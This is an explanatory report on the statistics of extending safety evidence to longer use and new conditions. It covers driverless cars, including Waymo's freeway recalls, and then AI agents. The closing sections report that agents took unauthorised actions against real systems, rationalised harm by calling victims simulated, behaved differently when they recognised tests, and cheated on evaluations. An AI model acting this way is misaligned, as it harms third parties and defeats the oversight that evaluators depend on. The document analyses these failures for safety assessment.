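A very faulty system would probably have failed already, and a slightly faulty one will probably survive the next 10,000 trials too. The worst case is a failure rate between these two, which gives about a 2.6 per cent chance of failure in those trials.

This figure depends only on the ratio of future to past exposure, so it is the same for going from 10,000 trials to 20,000 as from 10 million to 20 million. The total chance of failure over repeated doublings cannot exceed 10 per cent, because the assessor started with 90 per cent confidence that the system would never fail. But before the first trial there is no record to limit q, so the worst-case chance of failure is the full 10 per cent. The initial exposure must therefore be one where a failure would do limited harm.

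Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence in a system that never fails an assessor needs for different extensions.

| Future exposure, as a multiple of past exposure | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A growing fleet uses up its permitted exposure faster. In one example, five vehicles operate in a restricted site such as a mine for two years, accumulating 120 vehicle-months. With a prior of 92 per cent, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident about the next 600 vehicle-months. Those would last ten years with five vehicles, but only about ten months if a factory adds ten vehicles a month. If the factory adds three a month for the first year and ten after that, the period of confidence never falls below about 15 months, and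 it later lengthens as failure-free operation accumulates. With steady production, total exposure grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the past exposure takes about 2.45 times as long. After one failure-free year, the assessor can therefore be confident about roughly the next year and a half.

Hardly anyone could justify a high probability that a complex machine-learning system will never fail. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues therefore use confidence in a very low failure rate instead, which is a workable approximation for a short time. In their hypothetical example, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 per cent confidence that there will be no accident during testing. A simple calculation then allows three times as much future driving as the accident-free driving so far. One car drives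 in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, each covering 10,000 kilometres a month. After those 13 vehicle-months, nine cars can continue for a little over four months. The approximation holds for about 100 vehicle-months, over which even a car within the claimed accident rate could have a 1 per cent chance of an accident.

The method requires the vehicle and its use to stay the same, unless the developer can show that every change leaves the system at least as safe. Evidence from a different operational domain does not count without a further argument. A single accident also removes all confidence in the system's safety, because it disproves the claim that the system never fails. This is sensible early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. It makes less sense for a large fleet, because a fleet that meets a target of one accident per 100 million kilometres still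 has about a 10 per cent chance of an accident in its first 10 million, and about an even chance in its first 70 million. The paper leaves to future research how to handle the period after the first accidents but before there are enough to estimate a rate.

### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. If trials come in batches of 100 that always succeed or fail together, 30,000 clean trials amount to 300 independent ones, and they rule out failure rates above 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Real failures tend to cluster. Bad weather can cause a car to make a series of mistakes, and a program with corrupted memory may keep failing.

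Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that trials are independent, by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. In one example, an assessor is 75 per cent confident that software fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants confidence in a looser limit of 1 in 10,000. Failure-free trials always raise that confidence if the assessor is sure that trials are independent, but if the assessor has some doubt, confidence rises at first and starts to fall after enough failure-free trials.

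This happens because a very long run without failures looks suspicious. The test cases may all be unusually easy, or the test may be missing failures. Either way, an unreliable system could run indefinitely without a recorded failure, and the worst prior gives these explanations as much probability as the assessor's doubts allow. A few isolated failures can then leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they are evidence that failures do not all occur together and that the test can detect them.

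If the assessor can defend some probability that the system is perfect, as with a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, confidence levels off instead of collapsing in this way. With 70 per cent prior confidence in perfection and a 10 per cent prior probability that failures cluster, it can never exceed 87.5 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the assessor would have to put the probability of clustering below about 4 per cent before testing began. More failure-free trials cannot raise confidence past this limit, so the assessor needs other evidence, such as a check that the test cases include difficult ones.

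### When the record is incomplete

A clean record may also mean that nobody noticed the failures. If monitoring detects only half of them, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 60,000 apparently clean trials instead of 30,000.

A record that includes every failure can still mislead if it lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. It can brake needlessly or miss a danger, but some logs record only that an error occurred, not which kind. The assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the monitor makes at most about one error of either kind in 9 billion decisions.

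If the log contains no errors, it makes no difference whether the log records error types. Suppose the monitor makes one error after about 900 billion clean decisions. If the log does not record the error's type, the conservative calculation requires roughly 10 billion further clean decisions to restore the assessor's earlier confidence. If the log records the type, the calculation requires about 10 trillion, provided the assessor can defend a tiny minimum rate for each type of error. Without those minimum rates, no number of further clean decisions is enough.

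The more detailed record gives the less favourable answer because a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would almost never make a needless stop. One such stop is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good. A log that records only "one error" does not allow this argument, so an assessor who uses it in a supposedly worst-case calculation can be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of error types that fits the log and using the lowest confidence.

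Recording the type correctly can be hard. If a car brakes and no accident follows, analysts can't tell from that outcome whether it needed to brake. They have to work out, usually by simulation, what would have happened if it hadn't. The study assumes that they get this right, and its figures come from invented scenarios rather than the logs of a real fleet.

### How much depends on the prior

The obvious objection to confidence bootstrapping is that its result depends mostly on the prior. The worst-case chance of failure while doubling exposure is 2.6 per cent with a prior of 90 per cent, but 17 per cent with a prior of 50 per cent. No amount of past operation changes either figure. To be 95 per cent confident in a hundredfold extension, the assessor needs a prior of about 95 per cent. Bishop and colleagues concede that confidence in a period much longer than the past record must come mostly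 from the assessor's prior beliefs. They also give examples of such beliefs being badly wrong. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, although its developers had thought it good enough to launch.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, reply that leaving the prior out of the calculation does not remove the doubt. Suppose engineers claim that a new aircraft has at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight. The claim has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and if it is wrong the true figure could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The worst-case risk on the next flight is then

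0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. Lowering the claimed risk a thousandfold would hardly change the result, but cutting the chance that the claim is wrong from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the risk tenfold. Stating the prior shows where more checking would help and gives critics a definite number to challenge.

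The reply is a convincing argument for stating the prior, but it does not supply the prior itself. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. That could work for aircraft, which have a long record of certified designs and later accidents. A new kind of system has no such record, so an assessor may have little basis for putting the chance that it is perfect at 90 per cent rather than 50.

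Taking smaller steps reduces the dependence on the prior within each step, but not over the whole extension. An assessor with a prior of 50 per cent can extend exposure by a fifth and still be 95 per cent confident of no failure during that step. But if the operator repeats such steps until exposure has grown a hundredfold, the worst-case chance of at least one failure is about 48 per cent, the same as for making the whole extension at once. The advantage of steps is that the operator can stop after the first failure, before the fleet is large enough to produce many more.

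## Carrying evidence into conditions that were not tested

Bishop and colleagues can calculate how much confidence a taxi company's accident-free record supports if the company doubles its fleet on the same roads. Their calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so it no longer applies if the company sends the cars to a city with snow. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this assumption may not hold when road conditions change.

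A system's *operational domain* is the set of conditions it meets and how often each occurs. A taxi service's domain changes when the service enters a new city, when it starts using freeways, and when winter arrives in a city it already serves.

Suppose two cars drive identically on dry roads, but one skids off the road whenever it snows. After ten million dry miles, both cars have the same record. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than under the other. This record is equally likely for both cars, so it doesn't change the odds that a car can handle snow.

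Most people would trust a car more in snow after it had driven ten million miles safely in other conditions, and they may be right. Their trust relies on a further belief, for example that a car that handles rain well will probably handle light snow. A belief that links two domains in this way is a *bridging premise*. The record from the old domain supports a claim about the new one only as far as this premise is justified.

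IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) find this too strict. They argue that a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to determine how relevant it is.

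### A limit on how fast safety changes with distance

SafeOpt certifies untried settings by assuming a limit on how fast safety can change from one setting to another. Engineers can use the same idea to extend evidence from one operational domain to another if they can measure the distance between them. Suppose a car fails on at most 1 in 10,000 trips on roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h, and the failure rate rises by at most 1 in 10,000 for every extra 10 km/h. The car then fails on at most 4 in 10,000 trips on roads with a limit of 80 km/h. If that rate is acceptable, engineers can allow the car on those roads and use the results to decide whether to allow it on faster ones.

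Physics can support such a limit. Engineers know how braking distance grows with speed, and they can measure braking and sensor range on a closed track at speeds the cars have never driven in public. Tuning a spinal implant lacks this advantage because every measurement is a trial on the patient.

The premise fails when a small change in conditions has a large effect. A road that is wet at 1°C can be covered in ice at −1°C, with much less grip. The premise also fails if the measure of distance leaves out something important. Two freeways with the same speed limit, number of lanes and traffic may be at distance zero even though one has lanes closed for repairs.

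It is also hard to estimate how fast a failure rate changes from records with no failures. If a car completes 30,000 trips without a failure at each of two speeds, the rate at either speed could be anything from zero to about 1 in 10,000. The rate might therefore be the same at both speeds, or it might rise by about 1 in 10,000 from one to the other.

### A limit on how much the frequencies change

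Another premise is that the new domain contains the same situations as the old one in different proportions. Let q(i) be the chance that the car fails in a situation of type i, and let t(i) be the share of situations that are of that type. If q(i) is the same in both domains and no type is more than r times as common in the new one, then

new failure rate = Σ t_new(i) · q(i) ≤ r · Σ t_old(i) · q(i) = r · old failure rate

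Prinster and colleagues apply the same reweighting to a policy's actions rather than to the situations it encounters. If 30,000 clean trials have ruled out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 and r is 5, the failure rate in the new domain is at most 5 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 150,000 clean trials in the old domain.

Weather records, traffic counts and logs from human-driven cars can all support a value of r, because counting how often a situation occurs does not require a driverless car to face it. This makes the premise much easier to check than the failure rate.

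The calculation does not work for situations that never occurred in the old domain. The car might fail in all of them, so if they make up a share η of the new domain, the limit becomes r times the old rate plus η. When 1 per cent of situations are new, no amount of driving in the old domain can bring the limit below 1 per cent.

The premise can also fail because the types are too broad. A company's logs may use the single type "construction zone" for both city streets and freeways. If the car handles cones well at 40 km/h and badly at 100 km/h, then q(i) differs between the domains, and the limit is wrong even if the company has counted every construction zone correctly.

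### A belief that the new domain is no worse

An assessor who cannot quantify either kind of change may still have good reason to think that the new domain is at least as safe as the old one. Salako and colleagues give several examples of such reasons. Engineers may have tested the system in a deliberately stressful environment, where the situations it handles worst were more common than they will be in use. Or they may have moved an industrial controller to a plant that produces fewer of the inputs known to cause trouble for such devices.

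The same reasoning applies to changes to the system. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe stop, the new version should fail dangerously only where the old one would have, so it should be no less safe, whatever the old failure rate was. But additions and repairs occasionally make systems less safe, and Salako and colleagues suggest using the historical frequency of such cases to decide how much doubt to allow.

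A wrong judgement about which situations are difficult undermines the belief that the new conditions are no more dangerous. Suppose 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones are adverse, and that a car fails in 1 of 2,000 adverse scenarios and 1 of 50,000 ordinary ones. It then fails in 8.7 of every 100,000 scenarios in winter and 6.3 in summer. But if the adverse summer scenarios involve low sun instead of rain, and the car fails in 1 of 1,000 of those, the summer rate is 10.8, which is higher than the winter rate even though adverse scenarios are about a third less common.

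### From winter to summer

The shares of 14 and 9 per cent come from an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026). Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao ask how much a clean winter record should count when the same car keeps driving in the same city in summer. For each season, their assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most 1 of 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that the summer failure rate is no higher than the winter rate. The assessor wants to know how likely the summer rate is to be at most 1 in 1,000.

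With 200 clean summer scenarios, the reported confidence rises from 84.4 per cent with no winter record to 89.9 per cent with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios are estimated to replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit is estimated to level off after that.

Their method is conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's beliefs. The prior below fits all of them and follows the pattern Salako and colleagues derived for beliefs of this form.

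| Possible car | Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean winter scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both seasons | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| Bad in both seasons | 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| Bad only in summer | 10% | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| Bad only in winter | 10% | fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

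Winter driving can show that a car is probably not bad in both seasons. It provides no evidence against the car being bad only in summer, because such a car would have a perfect winter record. So even if winter driving ruled out the car being bad in both seasons, the probability that the car is good would be at most 87.5 per cent (odds of 7 to 1) before any summer driving. Only clean summer scenarios, or better reasons to believe that summer is no worse, can raise that limit.

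The published confidence figures look too high for the stated beliefs. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the prior in the table gives 82.7 per cent without a winter record and 84.7 per cent after 1,000 clean winter scenarios. This prior fits all the beliefs, so the worst-case figures cannot be higher than these, and the published 84.4 and 89.9 per cent cannot be worst cases. With this prior, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones instead of 120, which is still so few that the main finding holds.

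The same prior also shows what happens when the winter record gets longer.

| Clean winter scenarios | Confidence, with 200 clean summer scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% |
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.7% |
| 2,000 | 85.8% |
| 5,000 | 83.5% |
| 10,000 | 75.5% |
| 20,000 | 53.1% |

The benefit levels off after about 2,000 scenarios and then reverses. A car that fails once in 10,000 scenarios has a 14 per cent chance of completing 20,000 without a failure, so a very long clean record suggests that the car never fails in winter. In this prior, the only such car is bad in summer. The small drop after a single scenario occurs because one clean winter scenario rules out the car that always fails in winter, which is good in summer.

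The result also depends heavily on the assessor's 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and her co-authors base that figure on the smaller share of adverse scenarios in summer, but give no formula for deriving it. If the assessor were 95 per cent confident, 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones would give 88.5 per cent. At 80 per cent confidence, they would give 76.5 per cent, less than the assessor would have without any winter record.

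### From one city to another

Salako and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2021, in an example of a driverless car moving from City A to City B. The company is 90 per cent confident, for each city, that the car causes at most one fatality in 10 billion miles, which is a hundredth of the human rate. It is 95 per cent confident that City B is no worse than City A, and it wants 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver in City B. Their formula gives the following requirements.

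| Fatality-free miles in City A | Fatality-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 87 million |

At best, experience in City A reduces the requirement by more than three quarters, but a reduction that large takes 460 million miles. The company can never skip the test in City B, because under these beliefs the City A record can raise the odds to at most 17 to 1, a probability of 94.4 per cent, which is just short of the target.

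The saving disappears if the company is only 80 per cent confident that City B is no worse than City A. It then needs at least 87 million miles in City B, however good its record in City A. The old record helps in this calculation only if the company's confidence that City B is no worse exceeds its existing confidence that the car meets its own target there. For example, if the company is already 90 per cent sure that the car will meet that target, being 80 per cent sure that City B is no worse adds nothing.

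Hardly anyone believes that a car with a flawless record in one city must be unsafe in the next, and Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject that belief. They reply that the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule it out, so an assessor who finds it absurd should say what else they believe and defend it. For example, the assessor might believe that City B is equally likely to be no worse than City A however reliable the car proves in City A. A record from City A would then not change that probability. Salako and colleagues tested a weaker version of this condition, which delayed the reversal without preventing it, and left the full version to future work.

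### What regulators ask for

California has more formal rules for such expansions than most places. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company applying for its first permit to deploy driverless cars to have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain. These miles test the new conditions directly, so no bridging premise is needed, but they are far too few to establish safety alone. If no failure occurred in 50,000 miles, the company could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 17,000 miles, a rate more than 5,000 times the fatality rate of American drivers. If 1 per cent of the test miles were in fog, that would be only 500 miles.

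The rules for heavy trucks include a bridging premise. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that a company needs a million test miles before deployment, and that up to 400,000 of them may be driven outside California if the other domain is comparable and the company supplies equivalent safety data. Miles in a comparable domain thus count fully up to the cap, whereas the conservative calculations give partial credit, depending on the assessor's confidence in the comparison.

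A company that already has a permit must apply to the DMV before it enters new areas. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, a standard that has no numerical threshold. In November 2025, the DMV allowed Waymo to expand into more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The approval covered a change in both the system and the domain at once, a combination that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work.

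Waymo also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers, and *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how narrow the commission's review is. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, but told the agency that driving safety was a matter for the DMV. In August 2026 they approved the expansion on the basis of Waymo's passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car and how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children from riding.

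UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in a stated operational domain. If the domain changes, the developer must work out which parts of the argument are affected and update them. The standard does not set a required mileage or an acceptable failure rate. California now also requires a safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

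A safety case is an obvious place to state a bridging premise. A developer who wants to use city driving as evidence for freeways could write that the cars handle lane closures as reliably at freeway speed as on city streets, and a reviewer could then ask for the evidence. But a safety case does not settle how much the old record should count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find the same gap in the rules for railways and medical devices, which allow a new system to be judged equivalent to an old one without specifying how far that judgement should reduce the need for new tests. They say that in practice assessors tend to accept all of the old record or none of it.

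### What Waymo published about snow and freeways

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the company's approach to snow. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places, including Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It used closed courses to practise losing grip on ice, and simulation for rare events such as a heavy snowfall in New Orleans. It also planned to limit when its cars operate, depending on local conditions. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company opened its service to the public in Denver, as well as in San Diego and Tampa, in September 2026.

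The post's main premise for applying past evidence to new conditions is that Waymo is building a single system for all of them, so the same software can drive in foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver. It also cites more than 100 million driverless miles. Experience in fog is good evidence that the sensors work in poor visibility, but it shows little about braking on ice. The closed-course tests address that gap directly, but Waymo gave no failure rate or passing standard for any of them, so an outsider cannot judge how well the cars did.

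Waymo introduced driverless freeway trips in stages. It began with its own employees in Phoenix in January 2024, then opened the trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites "millions of miles" on freeways, along with testing and work with safety officials, but gives no failure rates or thresholds for passing.

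Millions of miles may contain few of the situations that matter. CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway (+ Important Note On Waymo’s Approach)* (2025) relays Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann's comment that critical events are rarer on freeways, so the company has fewer chances to see how its system handles them. Suppose a car meets a lane closure once every 20,000 freeway miles. Two million miles would then include about 100 closures. Even if the cars handled all of them correctly, the failure rate could still be 3 per cent per closure, and a large fleet would soon meet hundreds more.

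### The return from the freeways

Waymo's cars did fail at lane closures. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June.

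According to the report, the failures happened because the cars sometimes did not recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The recall covered only vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving. A record of handling cones on city streets would have been a poor guide to how the cars would handle freeway construction zones, because some of the failures came from how the cars responded to freeway hazards. The failures were also far from independent, since 12 of the 13 happened on two days.

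The corrections did not prevent the November incursion that preceded California's freeway ban. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a different freeway, and this also contributed to the ban. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV acted on entries into construction zones, which happen more often than injuries and so reveal a problem sooner.

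Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the order applied only in California. This was reasonable, because evidence of a fault carries over to new conditions more easily than evidence of safety. If cars in one state misread lane closures, cars running the same software elsewhere may well do so too. Months without an incident in Miami would be much weaker evidence that the cars in California were safe, since Miami might have had fewer closures.

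Narrowing the domain is also a quick way to reduce risk while engineers look for a remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier fault in which Waymo cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps before it had a permanent remedy.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, before freeways reopen to Waymo, the DMV wants the company to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel as the backup policy, so it can gather evidence there without relying on its record elsewhere.

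## Applying the rule to language models and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write, for example by running programs, sending email or changing files. When an agent has done well in tests, its developer faces the same kind of decision as Waymo and has to choose whether to give it new tasks, connect it to more systems or release it to more people.

Most parts of the rule have a counterpart here. A setting corresponds to a task, together with the agent's permissions and the people it works for. The safety function is a rate of violations, such as unauthorised deletions per 100,000 tasks, which has to stay below a limit instead of above one. A new stage of exploration is a wider release.

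| Part of the rule | Counterpart for an AI agent | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed set | Isolated tests | Yes, if the isolation works |
| Safety function | Rate of violations | Only for frequent, visible violations |
| Limit on change between nearby points | Limit on how much the rate differs between similar tasks | No |
| Function that stays the same | The same model at every stage | Rarely for long |
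| Backup policy | A monitor that blocks actions, or a person who approves them | Partly |
| Failure allowance δ | Accepted chance of ever approving an unsafe release | Easy to state, hard to justify |

Isolated tests are a natural seed set, because an agent that misbehaves on an isolated computer should harm nobody. But some tests in 2026 were not isolated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a computer security exercise and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found four incidents in its own security tests in which models broke into real systems. The instructions in those tests stated that the model had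 no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

### No measure of distance between tasks

SafeOpt can certify an untried setting by using its distance from a tried one. Software can turn task descriptions into lists of numbers and measure the distance between them, much as Sui and colleagues did with films. This would help only if violation rates changed slowly with that distance, which there is little reason to expect. For example, "Delete the temporary files" and "delete the customer files" differ by one word. Permissions also change in jumps, as when an agent gains the ability to send money.

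Anthropic's incidents show how much a seemingly small change to a familiar task can matter. The company regularly ran security exercises before releasing a model, but it had never tried one that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. When Anthropic later recreated these conditions in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time.

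### A model that keeps changing

Confidence bootstrapping requires the same system throughout, but developers often replace a language model within months, and the new one may behave differently. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs of AISI's exercise. Other models did so in only one of their 79 runs, which would have given little warning about Mythos 5. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra misbehaved similarly in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models.

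Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks a day without a violation, and its developer replaces the model after 60 days. The 600,000 clean tasks rule out violation rates above 1 in 200,000, but only for the old model. Applying this bound to the new model requires a further assumption, for example that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

Anthropic has relied on premises of this kind. It argued in 2025 that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines a narrower argument from February 2026, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. This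 argument assumes that risk rises with capability, much as cancer trials assume that toxicity rises with dose. The assumption is plausible for catastrophes that take great skill to cause, but a weaker model may still break ordinary rules more often.

### Harms that are too rare to count

Agents can build up a safety record faster than cars can. To rule out a rate above one unauthorised deletion per 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 tasks without one. A thousand users who each give the agent 30 tasks a day would supply that many in ten days. This method does not work for a catastrophe that must never happen.

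For harms between these extremes, the measured rate depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs in which a model had attacked real systems, or one in 69 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and the rest probably had no real system to attack. Six of the seven runs came from an earlier search of about 141,000 security transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 23,500. In the recreated exercise the rate was 80 per cent. A violation rate therefore has to be reported with the operational domain it applies to.

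METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue establishes that such behaviour occurs, but nobody can calculate its rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out and how many incidents went unreported.

Detection is also incomplete. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its tests, and treats the measured rates as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, and one of the four incidents was in that set.

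The harm from violations can also grow while their rate stays steady. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage. If so, a safety function for agents should weight violations by severity, but then the rare, severe violations matter most, and there is the least data on them.

### What an average over 25 scenarios can support

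In an invented example, an evaluator tests three agents in 25 scenarios and publishes how often each agent cheats. Every scenario has the same number of runs, so each can add at most 4 percentage points to an agent's average. The last column below shows how concentrated the cheating could be, given this limit.

| Agent | Runs with cheating | Scenarios needed, if the agent cheated in every run of them |
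|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.25 |
| B | 4% | 1 |
| C | 62% | 15.5 |

These averages are good evidence of large differences between agents. Agent C must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, because cheating in every run in 15 scenarios would give an average of only 60 per cent. But the difference between A and B could come from a single scenario. B's average could also be the same whether it cheated occasionally in every scenario or always in one kind of task, and a user who needs that kind of task would want to know which it did.

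The averages also do not estimate how often an agent cheats in ordinary use, unless the scenarios are a random sample of users' tasks. Even if 25 kinds of task were sampled at random and the agent cheated in none of them, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it cheats in at most about 11 per cent of kinds of task.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

SafeOpt assumes that a reading differs from the true value only by noise. An agent that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, which would make the test readings systematically wrong. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, but breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the others. Its violation rate in tests is 1 per cent. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its violation rate in real use is 10 per cent, and more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the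 1 per cent rate.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) looks for the causes of the unauthorised behaviour in AISI's July exercise. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes replays of the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was acting against were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that real people would be harmed. Models from other developers gave similar results. Asking a model what it would do, or whether an action is harmful, is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

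Newer Claude models misbehaved less in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Either would produce the same test results but different behaviour in use, so the replays alone can't show which explanation is correct.

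Tests could also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's recreation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 engaged in the harmful behaviours about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying that figure to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to still count such behaviour as important evidence. This seems right, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when it was attacking real systems.

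### How developers decide now

Developers mostly base these decisions on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would create intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Developers test for those capabilities and use the results in decisions about development and release. A model can pass because it lacks the capability or because the safeguards seem adequate, and neither judgement requires measuring the rate of violations in use.

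Outside evaluators work mainly with the same kind of evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. This evidence may be enough for a preliminary view of what a model can do, but finding a violation that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would take a far longer record.

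Some AI models are released in stages. In spring 2026, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected industry partners, so that they could prepare for a model with unusual skill at computer security. That stage was meant to reduce harm from a capability Anthropic already knew about, whereas a stage in SafeOpt is meant to find out whether the next one is safe.

### Anthropic's risk report and the formal rule

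Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the fullest public case for continuing to use such models. Its section on misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". Anthropic argues that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it had. Anthropic rates this risk "low" overall, up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

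Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four less confident arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. The combined strength of these arguments depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each one alone cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. If the arguments are independent, together they cut the odds to 1/81 of their starting value. If all four rely on models behaving the same way whether or not they detect a test, the combined reduction could be little more than threefold.

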